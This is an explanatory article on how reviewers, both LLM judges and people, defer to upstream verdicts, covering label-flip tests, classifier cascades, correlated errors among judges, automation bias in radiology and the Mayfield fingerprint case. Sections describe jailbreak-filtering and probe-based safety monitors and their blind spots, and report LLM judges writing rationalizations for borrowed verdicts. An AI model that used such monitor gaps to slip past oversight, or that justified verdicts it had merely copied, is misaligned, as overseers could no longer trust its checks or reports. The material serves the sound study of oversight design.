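# When AI reviewers inherit verdicts from upstream models in automated pipelines

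## What it means for one model to review another's verdict

Automated review pipelines judge an item in stages. An early component, often a small classifier, gives an *upstream verdict* on the item in the form of a score, a label or a note. A later component, the *reviewer*, checks the item and gives its own verdict. The reviewer can be a person but is now often an LLM judge, a large language model that grades, classifies or approves something. Engineers build such pipelines to look for money laundering, moderate posts and sort warnings about insecure code. The reviewer can often see the upstream verdict, and in experiments from 2026, LLM judges that saw it tended to adopt it and give reasons for it, even when it was wrong.

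*Who Makes the Decision?* (Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audits a pipeline that assesses Bitcoin transactions. In rough outline, a detector first gives a transaction a risk score, such as 0.90 out of 1. An investigator agent, which is a language model that can call tools, then gathers information on the linked wallets, and another agent retrieves clauses from anti-money-laundering rules. An LLM judge receives all of this in its prompt, including the score, and returns a verdict with a justification that cites the clauses. The justification is fluent, but an analyst cannot tell from it alone whether the judge would have reached the same verdict on the same transaction with a score of 0.10.

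Having a larger model review only what a smaller one picks out saves time, computing power and money, which explains much of why pipelines are built this way. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes small, fast classifiers that pick out content touching on areas such as biology or self-harm, which a reasoning model called Safety Reasoner then reviews. Even so, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing power in some launches. Reasoning models need so much time and computation that they are hard to run on everything a platform carries, according to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*. Platforms also earn very little on each post, as *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small model for labelling content, points out. They may have to check a great many posts, and Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announces a phased move to AI-first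 enforcement across billions of pieces of content. *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements* (2025) estimates that checking 10,000 sites would take about 14 hours if a smaller model picked out likely adult websites and a larger one checked only those, a quarter of the time the larger model would need alone.

Other pipelines add a second stage because people don't trust the first. Static analysers, programs that search code for defects without running it, raise so many false alarms that developers cite them as a main reason for not using the tools. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, describe systems that pass those warnings to an LLM to filter out the false ones. Some pipelines also use an LLM to provide a written explanation. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes LLMs that explain a moderation case and point human moderators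 to the relevant policy clause.

A reviewer that copies the upstream model's flag is useless as a second opinion. If it also explains the verdict, it is arguably worse than useless, because the reader gets a *rationalization*, an explanation written to fit a verdict reached on other grounds. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tests for this by showing judges true, flipped and placebo labels and checking whether the explanation changes while the verdict stays the same.

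### How the upstream verdict gets in

The simplest way to pass a verdict to a reviewing model is in a metadata field. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) used cases from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. They gave a larger model, GPT-4.1, each case's record, which included the label a small model, Llama-3-8B, had already assigned.

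An agent can also request a verdict by calling a classifier as a tool. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) tested this with a graph neural network that sorted research papers by subject using their citation links. The agent's final answer matched the classifier's 97.6% to 99.2% of the time, but matched the answer the same agent gave without the tool only 17% to 37% of the time.

Sometimes the verdict is a note that someone writes into the prompt. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) told a judge that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and found requirements unmet. Liu and Gao's notes came from a code analyser, and some were fabricated to give a *false assurance* that a missing safety check existed or a *false alarm* that an existing check was missing.

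The last route is easy to overlook. Chaughule and colleagues deleted every score from the judge's prompt, but the investigator that gathered the evidence had seen the scores. The number of wallets it had looked up, and whether it had run out of steps, still helped to predict whether the score had been high or low. So deleting a field is not enough to produce *blind review*, in which the upstream verdict stays hidden until the reviewer has committed to its own. Selection can also reveal the verdict, because a reviewer that receives only flagged items is in effect told that each item was flagged.

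### Deference and its neighbours

A reviewer shows *deference* when its verdict on an item is closer to the upstream verdict than it would be if the reviewer had not seen it. The term does not imply a mistake. A junior doctor who changes a diagnosis after hearing from a specialist is deferring, and usually should. For decades, psychologists have studied *automation bias*, people's habit of following an automated aid instead of checking for themselves.

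*Anchoring* is the pull of a previously shown value on a later judgment, even when the value carries no information. In the classic demonstration, which Kapetanovic and colleagues recount, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. Those who saw the wheel stop at 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%. The wheel's number deserved no weight, but a detector's score usually deserves some. In one of their tests, Kapetanovic and colleagues drew the "prior scores" at random but presented them to the judge as genuine, so the judge had no information showing that they were worthless. The test can therefore show that judgments stop being independent, but not that models follow numbers labeled as random.

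*Sycophancy* is agreement with a user's views. A classifier's label doesn't come from anyone in the conversation, and models treat it differently from a user's opinion. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) gave models the same proposed answer to an arithmetic problem either as a user's statement or as a tool's output. The models put more weight on their own earlier leaning when the answer came from the user than when it came from the tool. A model's score on a sycophancy test is therefore a poor predictor of how far it will follow a classifier.

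Finally, two models can make the same mistake without either seeing the other's answer, because they may share training data or the item may be misleading. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 222 cases that Llama-3-8B had labelled wrongly. Without Llama's label, GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong label in 65.77% of cases. When it was shown the label and its accompanying metadata, that rose to 81.53%, and the share it labelled correctly fell from 21.62% to 11.26%. Most of the agreement would have occurred without the label, so only the extra 16 points count as deference. Production logs record only the agreement rate with the label shown, so they can't be used to separate deference from shared error.

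### When following the flag is correct

Probability theory gives a benchmark for how much a reviewer should defer. It is easiest to state in odds, the chance that an item is bad divided by the chance that it is fine:

*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the flag × likelihood ratio of the reviewer's own reading, given the flag*

A signal's likelihood ratio is the rate at which it appears on bad items divided by the rate at which it appears on fine ones.

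Suppose 1% of items are bad, and the detector flags 90% of the bad items and 5% of the fine ones. Of 10,000 items, 100 are bad, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 fine ones. So 90 of the 585 flagged items are bad, and a flag raises the probability that an item is bad from 1% to 15.4%. In terms of odds, a flag multiplies the initial 1/99 by 18 (90% divided by 5%), which gives about 0.18.

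Suppose the reviewer examines each item and recognises 90% of bad ones but wrongly condemns 10% of fine ones. Assume these rates also hold among the flagged items. A "bad" reading multiplies the odds that an item is bad by 0.90/0.10 = 9, and a "fine" reading divides them by 9. The reviewer should raise its estimate from 15.4% to 62% after a "bad" reading and lower it to 2% after a "fine" one. It should stay at 15.4% only if it can learn nothing from the item.

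A reviewer sometimes has almost no evidence of its own. The transaction features in Chaughule and colleagues' Bitcoin data are anonymous numbers, which mean very little to a language model, while the detector ranks a random illicit transaction above a random licit one about 87% of the time. Chaughule and colleagues grant that following the detector in this case is "not irrational". But even complete deference is different from repeating the label, because a flagged item in the worked example is still more than five times as likely to be fine as bad. A reviewer that answers "bad" with no other evidence therefore overstates what the detector's flag shows, unless "bad" only means "worth a closer look".

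The opposite policy, ignoring the flag on principle, discards a signal worth a factor of 18. Kawada and Kellis make the general point that a receiver inherits every error of its source if it always defers, and loses whatever the source could have contributed if it always resists.

The words "given the flag" in the formula matter a great deal. Suppose the detector and the reviewer read the same evidence, and whatever fools the detector tends to fool the reviewer. Among the 495 fine items that the detector flagged, the reviewer might then condemn 50% instead of 10%. Its "bad" reading now multiplies the odds by only 1.8, and the right answer is 25%, where the naive calculation gives 62%. If the reviewer is a perfect copy of the detector, its reading adds nothing and the answer stays at 15.4%. Treating the two as independent in these cases is *double counting*: one piece of evidence enters the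 sum twice. People further down the line can make the same mistake. An analyst who sees a flag and a concurring judge may count two witnesses, when the judge merely repeated the flag. (How many errors get through the pipeline as a whole is a separate calculation, since it includes the items the detector never passed on.)

Kawada and Kellis illustrate the danger of shared errors with a faulty calculator that returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15 instead of 127. A model already prone to answering 137 may treat the calculator's output as confirmation of its own mistake. Across more than ten million trials, they found that models adopt their own characteristic errors more readily than other errors.

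An ideal reasoner that receives an outside answer keeps its earlier log-odds at full weight, 1, and adds the new evidence to them. On arithmetic problems, all nine models measured gave their earlier log-odds a weight between 0.20 and 0.65. At a weight of 0.4, earlier odds of 9 to 1 shrink to about 2.4 to 1 before the model adds the evidence from the outside answer. The models discard part of what they had already worked out, which is a different fault from double counting.

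### The label-flip test

An experimenter can use the *label-flip test* to find out whether a reviewer defers to the upstream verdict. The reviewer judges the same evidence twice, with only the upstream verdict changed, and the experimenter counts how often the reviewer's own verdict changes. The upstream verdict can be a flag in one run and an all-clear in the other, or it can be hidden in one run and shown in the other.

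Brown and colleagues ran the blind version on judges that inspect the finished work of AI agents. Automatic checks supplied the correct answers. Each judge assessed every item three times without a note, and the majority verdict counted as its blind verdict. It then assessed the item three more times with a note that contradicted that verdict. For one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the results over 978 items were:

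| | Right with note in view | Wrong with note in view | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right when blind** | 653 | 78 | 731 |
| **Wrong when blind** | 81 | 166 | 247 |
| **Total** | 734 | 244 | 978 |

The *flip rate* is the share of all verdicts that changed, which was 159 of 978, or 16.3%. A *harmful flip* is a verdict that was correct without the upstream verdict and becomes wrong when a wrong one is shown. This happened to 78 of the 731 verdicts that could have changed in this way, so the harmful flip rate was 10.7%. A *helpful correction* is a change from wrong to right when a right verdict is shown. There were 81 out of a possible 247, or 32.8%.

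The note changed one verdict in six, but accuracy barely moved, from 74.7% to 75.1%. Comparing accuracy alone would therefore miss the note's effect. The small net change also depends on the experiment's design. The note always contradicted the blind verdict, so it was wrong about three times in four. If the same two rates held elsewhere, an upstream component would raise this judge's accuracy when it was right in more than about a quarter of their disagreements, and lower it when it was right less often.

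The ideal flip rate is not zero, because seeing the upstream flag can justify a different verdict. In the worked example, a blind reviewer starts with a 1% probability that an item is bad. If it reads the item as bad, that probability should rise to only 8%, and the reviewer should pass the item. If it has also seen the flag, the same reading should bring the probability to 62%, and the reviewer should condemn the item. An ideal reviewer therefore flips on every such item, and when the flag happens to be false, the test records a harmful flip even though the reasoning was sound. One of the test's several limits is that the raw count does not separate these flips from copying.

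Noise can also flip a verdict. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) reports that an LLM judge working on database migrations changed 16.2% of its verdicts between two calls on identical input, even with the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. That is almost exactly the flip rate in the table. The majority votes in Brown and colleagues' design reduce this noise. A flip rate based on a single pair of calls lacks this protection, so it needs to be compared with a second run on unchanged input.

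## Classifier cascades and what a second stage adds

Engineers were chaining classifiers long before they had language models, and the best-known chain is a face detector. *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes a detector that moves a small window across a photograph at many positions and sizes and decides whether each window contains a face. The 130 test photographs contained 507 faces but yielded about 75 million windows. With so many windows, even a very low *false positive rate*, the share of non-faces that a classifier wrongly accepts, produces many errors. One classifier built from 200 image features found 95% of faces and wrongly accepted one non-face in 14,084. At that rate, 75 million windows would produce more than 5,000 false detections.

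More features would have made this classifier more accurate, but also slower on every window. Viola and Jones instead split the work among 38 classifiers in a row, which they called a *cascade*. The first uses only two features, one of which measures whether the area around the eyes is darker than the cheeks. The detector discards any window this classifier rejects and passes the rest to a classifier with ten features, then to larger ones. Only a window that passes all 38 counts as a face. Most windows fail at one of the first two stages, so the detector computes about 8 of its 6,060 features for the average window.

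Later stages can't recover a face that an earlier stage rejected, so the early stages have to be lenient. Viola and Jones set the first threshold so low that nearly every face passed, along with about half of the non-faces.

### Why the rates multiply

Viola and Jones trained every stage on the same faces but different non-faces. For the first stage, they picked windows at random from about 9,500 photographs without faces. For each later stage, they ran the unfinished cascade over photographs without faces and trained on the windows it wrongly accepted. These windows are harder to classify than typical ones, and at the same detection rate the later stages have higher false positive rates.

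In a longer paper from 2004, Viola and Jones set out the arithmetic. Let *d* be a stage's detection rate, the share of faces it accepts, and *f* its false positive rate. The rates for a cascade of *K* stages are:

*D = d₁ × d₂ × … × d_K*

*F = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_K*

Ten stages that each accept 99% of faces and 30% of non-faces will together accept about 90% of faces (0.99¹⁰) and about six in a million non-faces (0.3¹⁰), even though any one stage alone would be a poor detector.

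Multiplying the rates is exact only if each rate is measured on the items that reach that stage. Viola and Jones define their rates this way, "on the examples that get through to it". Suppose an engineer instead tests two stages separately on all windows and finds that each accepts 30% of non-faces. Multiplying gives 9%, which is right if the two stages err independently. If both accept the same non-faces, the second stage removes none of them and the true figure is 30%. This is why the earlier odds calculation used the reviewer's rates on flagged items.

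The extra stages mainly increased speed. Viola and Jones compared a cascade of ten 20-feature classifiers with a single 200-feature classifier trained on the same examples. The two were about equally accurate, but the cascade ran nearly ten times faster.

### Passing the score forward on purpose

A stage in the Viola–Jones cascade examines the window without the earlier stages' scores, so a window that barely passed looks the same as one that passed easily. *Boosting Chain Learning for Object Detection* (2003) argues that this discards useful information. To keep 96% of faces overall, each of 20 stages has to keep 99.8% of them. That forces each threshold far below the point where the stage best separates faces from non-faces, and the scores above the threshold still carry information. In the paper's alternative, each stage adds its own weighted votes to a running total, and the detector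 rejects the window if the total is too low. On a standard test set, this design found more faces than an ordinary cascade for the same number of false positives. Bourdev and Brandt's *soft cascade* (2005) replaces the separate stages with one long classifier that keeps a running score and can reject a window after any feature.

*Stacked Generalization* (Wolpert, 1992) gives a general method for learning how much weight to give earlier models' predictions. It holds out one example, trains the first-level models on the rest, and has them predict the held-out answer. Their predictions, paired with the correct answer, become one training example for a second-level model. Over many such rounds, the second-level model learns which answer tends to be right for each combination of predictions. Holding examples out matters because a model can score perfectly on examples it has memorised, and a second-level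 model trained on those predictions would give it too much weight. The method also works with a single first-level model, whose errors the second level learns to estimate and correct. *Issues in Stacked Generalization* reports the best results when the second level receives the first-level models' confidence as well as their predictions.

Showing the earlier stage's score to a later stage is not in itself a fault. In all these designs the later stage benefits from the score, because training uses correct labels to set how much weight it gets. If the score were uninformative, that weight would fall to about zero.

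A prompted LLM judge has no such fitted weight. If an engineer puts a risk score of 0.90 in the prompt, the score's effect on the verdict depends on the model's general training, which normally includes nothing about that detector's track record. The judge might happen to give the score the right weight, but nothing in the pipeline ensures it.

### What copying does to 100,000 items

Suppose the detector from the earlier odds calculation, which flags 90% of bad items and 5% of fine ones, runs on 100,000 items, of which 1,000 are bad. It flags 900 bad items and 4,950 fine ones, 5,850 in all. A reviewer then checks only the flagged items. When it judges for itself, it recognises 90% of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 10% of the fine ones.

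If the reviewer always judges independently, it keeps 810 bad items and 495 fine ones, so 62% of the items it keeps are bad, as in the odds calculation. If it instead copies the flag in 80% of cases and judges independently in the other 20%, it keeps 98% of the flagged bad items (80% + 20% × 90%) and 82% of the flagged fine ones (80% + 20% × 10%).

| | Bad items kept | Fine items kept | Total kept | Share of kept items that are bad | Share of flags confirmed |
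|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Detector alone** | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 | 15% | – |
| **With an independent reviewer** | 810 | 495 | 1,305 | 62% | 22% |
| **With a reviewer that copies 80% of flags** | 882 | 4,059 | 4,941 | 18% | 84% |

The copying reviewer's one advantage is that it wrongly clears only 18 bad items, against 90 for the independent reviewer. But an operator who cared only about missed cases could drop the reviewer, save the money and keep all 900 bad items flagged.

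The last column can also mislead operators, who often lack correct labels and may judge the detector by how often the reviewer confirms its flags. The detector's *precision*, the share of its flags that are truly bad, is 15%, but the copying reviewer's confirmations make it look like 84%. An operator who believed that figure might let the detector act without review, or train the next detector on the confirmed items, most of which are fine. The independent reviewer confirms one false alarm in ten, so its figure of 22% is also too high, but it would still show the operator that most flags are wrong.

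A sample of flagged items with correct labels allows a correction. If the reviewer confirms 98% of bad flags, 82% of fine ones and 84.46% overall, the true share of bad flags, *x*, solves:

*0.98x + 0.82(1 − x) = 0.8446*

This gives about 15%. But when the reviewer confirms nearly everything, a small sampling error changes the result a lot. If the sample estimate had been 81% or 83% instead of 82%, the result would have been 20% or 10%, respectively. For the independent reviewer, the same one-point error would change the result by only about one point.

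### Cascades of language models

People began using cascades with language models largely to save money. FrugalGPT (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) sends a question to a cheap model, has a small scoring model rate the answer, and calls a more expensive model only if the rating is low. The expensive model answers the question from scratch and doesn't review the cheap model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists several later systems that choose between models in other ways. HybridLLM (2024) uses a lightweight language model to send each question to either a small or a large LLM. AutoMix combines outputs from several models using confidence scores and learned routing. Rabanser and colleagues (2025) work on cascades that hand questions over according to the model's confidence.

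Companies now also use cascades as safety filters. Cunningham and colleagues, at Anthropic, built theirs to stop *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Its first stage is a *linear probe*, a tiny classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it guards. The probe monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. As in the face detector, the first stage can afford to flag a lot, because a flag leads to a closer look and not to a refusal. The larger classifier scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, both on a log-odds scale:

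*final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score*

The probe's score therefore counts for slightly more than the classifier's, but it enters the sum after the classifier has given its own score. In related experiments, Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights that let the fewest attacks through. This resembles stacking, except that they tuned the weights on the same test set they used to measure success. Wolpert's held-out examples are meant to avoid this overlap.

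Google DeepMind's design uses the first score to decide which items a second model should judge. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks and set two thresholds for the probe's score. The system treats requests below the lower threshold as harmless and those above the upper one as harmful. An LLM classifies the requests in between, which made up about 8% of cases in one configuration. Its input is a fixed prompt followed by the request, without the probe's score. From receiving a request, the LLM could infer at most that the probe was unsure. The drawback is that no second model checks the probe's confident mistakes.

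OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes two inputs, a policy and the content to classify. Neither is meant for an earlier score, although a developer could paste one into either. OpenAI does not state whether its internal Safety Reasoner receives scores from the small classifiers that select content for it. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that in biology, the small classifier determines whether content is about biology at all. The topic label alone would give a reviewer little to copy, because it does not indicate whether the content breaks a policy.

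### Blind reviewers that make the same mistakes

Hiding the upstream score prevents copying, but two models can still make mistakes on the same items. Viola and Jones ran into this problem when they trained three similar face detectors and took a majority vote. With 10 false detections on the test set, voting raised the share of faces found from 76.1% to 81.1%. With 95 false detections, the share rose only from 92.9% to 93.2%. They attributed the modest gains to correlated errors.

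Language models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the Helm leaderboard (71 models), compared with 33% by chance, and 42% of the time on HuggingFace's (349 models), compared with 13% by chance. Using a reviewer from a different company helps only a little. After adjusting for accuracy and other factors, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often on Helm and 7 percentage points more often on HuggingFace than models from different companies. More accurate models shared more errors, even across companies and architectures.

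Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge, because the judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The 100,000-item example had the same false precision, but here the judge reached its own answers without seeing anyone else's. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pair of model and judge against correct labels.

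Their agreement rates don't carry over directly to a reviewer that can only answer "bad" or "fine". Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so what matters is how often both models are wrong on the same items. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that adjusts for chance. With two options and no probabilities, it reduces to an older measure called *error consistency*:

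*(observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)*

The overlap is the share of items that both models get right or both get wrong. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate would overlap on 82% of items (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so an overlap of 82% scores 0 and complete overlap scores 1.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. LLM judges also gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of answers from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the test, Llama scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. All nine judges showed this pattern after controlling for accuracy. The finding is still a correlation,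 because Goel and colleagues could not make a model less similar to another without also changing its abilities.

Work from 2026 converts such correlations into a number of "effective" votes. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the formula is:

*effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)*

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine LLM judges, making them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. A detector and a reviewer with the same correlation would together be equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. *Blind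 to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) points out that an average can also hide the value of a second signal that helps on only a small, identifiable set of items.

In the 100,000-item example, a blind reviewer that accepted half of the detector's false alarms would confirm 56% of its flags without copying any of them.

Giving the second stage a different kind of evidence may help more than using a model from another vendor. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe, which reads the guarded model's activations, with classifiers that read the text of the exchange. When they ranked a set of jailbreak attempts, the rankings of two text classifiers correlated more closely than those of the probe and a text classifier, although all of them had been trained on the same kind of data. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers.

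## Human reviewers who see a verdict first

Most of the early evidence on automation bias comes from flight simulators. In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied people who flew with an automated aid that warned them of problems, and distinguished two kinds of error. An *omission error* happens when a person misses a problem because the aid failed to report it. A *commission error* happens when a person follows the aid's wrong prompt without checking it or despite contradictory information. Omission errors therefore follow a false assurance, which may be only the aid's silence, and many commission errors follow a false alarm.

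*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students. They steered with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half of them had an aid that announced these events, and knew that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

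Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. They still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84, because the aid was right so often. They underestimated its accuracy, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%.

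In a follow-up with 144 students, two-person crews made as many omission and commission errors as people working alone. Neither telling students that they must verify every prompt nor adding the word "Verify" to each prompt had a significant effect. Only explicit training about the two kinds of error helped, and it cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors.

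Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explain both errors by attention. A person with several tasks has to divide attention among them. A task that a reliable machine already performs is an obvious one to watch less closely, and each time the machine turns out to be right, checking seems less necessary. This explains omission errors, since a person who has stopped watching a gauge can't see it enter the red zone. Commission errors are harder to explain, because some people look at the contradicting gauge and follow the machine anyway. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that a person can look at a display without taking in what it shows. In the studies they reviewed, experts made these errors as well as novices, and practice and instructions did not prevent them.

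### Wrong suggestions in mammography

In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested whether professional experience protects a reader from a wrong suggestion. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image was a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The radiologists chose the correct category this often:

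| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was correct, so anyone who checked only those cases would have concluded that experience made no difference. Even the very experienced group was right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated the danger.

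The gap between the columns is not a harmful flip rate. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged they had not measured how the same radiologists performed without AI. The gap may therefore reflect correct suggestions raising the left-hand figures as well as wrong ones lowering the right-hand figures. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* also stresses that the system was simulated, so the figures measure how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not how they perform with a product in use.

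In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later, they judged the same cases with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious regions. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median *sensitivity*, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39%. This is a large omission effect, but every reader did the unaided round first, so the design can't fully separate the AI's influence from the passage of time or a change in habits.

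False alarms had the opposite effect to the one expected from automation bias. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' median *specificity*, the share of healthy cases they cleared, rose from 21% unaided to 39% with the AI. The low starting point shows how misleading these images were even without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of them, a normal mammogram on which six of ten readers marked a suspicious area when unaided. Only two did so with the AI, although it had placed three marks on the image. Those marks had suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and the readers may have found the low scores reassuring. If so, they were still deferring to the AI's scores, which led them to clear the case even though the marks were false positives.

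The eye-tracking results only weakly support the attentional account. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without, a drop of about 6%, while sensitivity fell by almost half. Readers may have looked at much the same places but judged what they saw differently.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) found that false alarms misled inexperienced readers of brain scans. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, these readers rated 23.3% of the scans unremarkable, compared with 63.3% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% unremarkable in both conditions. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, but the pattern matches that of Dratsch and colleagues, with the suggestion having more influence on readers who could tell less from the image.

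Some of this deference is justified, because by the odds calculation at the start, a novice with weak evidence should give more weight to a good detector. These experiments also contain far more AI errors than a clinic would see. AI can help when the mix of cases is more ordinary. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* found that readers were more accurate overall on 150 mammography examinations with AI support than without it.

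Breast screening also provides evidence on how reviewers respond to another person's verdict. In England two readers examine each mammogram, and some centres let the second see the first one's decision while others hide it. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper et al., 2022) compared these practices using records of about 1.1 million women at 43 centres. When the first reader had recalled a woman for more tests, the second was more likely to recall her too if the decision was visible. Where the second reader was blind, the odds of recall were about 8% lower overall, with no clear difference in cancers found, and 22.1% of recalled women had cancer, against 20.6% elsewhere. The benefit is modest, and the centres may have differed in other ways, but the data come from routine screening with no planted errors.

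### The Mayfield fingerprint

In March 2004 terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid, killing almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image abroad for help. The FBI's computer searched millions of stored prints and returned 20 candidates, one of them from Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An FBI examiner concluded that the print was Mayfield's. A second examiner, John Massey, verified the match knowing that a colleague had already made it, and the unit chief, Michael Wieners, reviewed the result and agreed.

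All three were wrong, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006). The Spanish police reported in April that their own comparison was negative, but the FBI sent an examiner to Madrid to defend the match and arrested Mayfield on 6 May. A court-appointed fingerprint expert then agreed with the FBI. Soon afterwards the Spanish police identified the print as belonging to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, and the FBI withdrew its identification. Mayfield had spent 14 days in custody.

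The two men's prints were unusually alike. Ten of the points that the FBI matched to Mayfield, places where a ridge ends or splits, also matched Daoud. A search through millions of prints is likely to turn up such near misses, because the computer returns the closest prints even when the right person isn't in the database. After finding these ten points, the examiners started to see other points in the blurred print that matched Mayfield's but weren't really there. They were using Mayfield's print to interpret the blurred one, which the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General calls circular reasoning. They also explained away differences, attributing one part of the print that didn't match Mayfield's to a separate touch, possibly by another person.

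Some members of an international panel of fingerprint experts called the verification "tainted" because the verifier, Massey, knew the first examiner's conclusion. But the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General did not find enough evidence that this had caused the error. Massey had declined an interview and left no notes of his reasoning. Other witnesses described him as hard to influence, he did not depend on the first examiner for work or promotion, and he had waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding. The court's expert, who had no FBI colleagues to please, made the same mistake.

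That last argument is weaker than it looks, because the court had asked the expert to review the FBI's identification, so he was independent of the FBI but not blind to its verdict. His agreement could have come from deference, the misleading similarity of the prints, or both, and nobody ran the blind comparison that would have shown which. Wieners did admit that respect for his two colleagues had biased his review, though his role did not require a full re-examination.

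Examiners at the laboratory told the investigators that verifiers almost never refused to confirm an identification. Wieners had not had to resolve any disputes since becoming unit chief in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. This could be because the first examiners were careful or because verifiers rarely challenged them.

### Re-examined prints and blind verification

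In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in real casework about five years earlier. The examiners did not recognise the prints, and a colleague told them that these were the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Mayfield case. Three now said that the prints did not match, one said there was too little information to decide, and one stood by the original verdict.

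This is close to a label-flip test with people, but it lacks a control for ordinary inconsistency. Dror and Charlton (2006) added one in *Why Experts Make Errors*. Six examiners each judged eight pairs of prints from their own past cases, half with a misleading story, such as a suspect's confession, and half without. They changed 4 of 24 verdicts with a story and 2 of 24 without one. Examiners contradicted themselves even when nobody had tried to influence them, and a difference of two verdicts is too small to show that the stories had any effect. The five-person experiment may have had a larger result because it used a much stronger cue, telling examiners outright that the match was a known error.

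After the Mayfield case, an internal FBI team proposed *blind verification*. For one identification in each laboratory report, the verifier would receive decoy prints along with the real ones. In up to 10% of these packages, no examiner would have found a match, so the verifier could not assume that one existed. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General supported the idea but doubted this version because, in a case with several identifications, the verifier would know which check was blind and could relax on the others. The office suggested mixing non-matches into all verifications and not letting the first examiner choose them. One of its consultants warned that it is hard to find non-matches similar enough to be challenging, and that easy ones test very little.

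How a disagreement is handled also matters. The FBI's procedure treated a refusal to verify as a conflict that a supervisor had to resolve, which might end with the verifier being persuaded to agree or declared wrong. The Inspector General recommended that a new examiner start the examination again instead.

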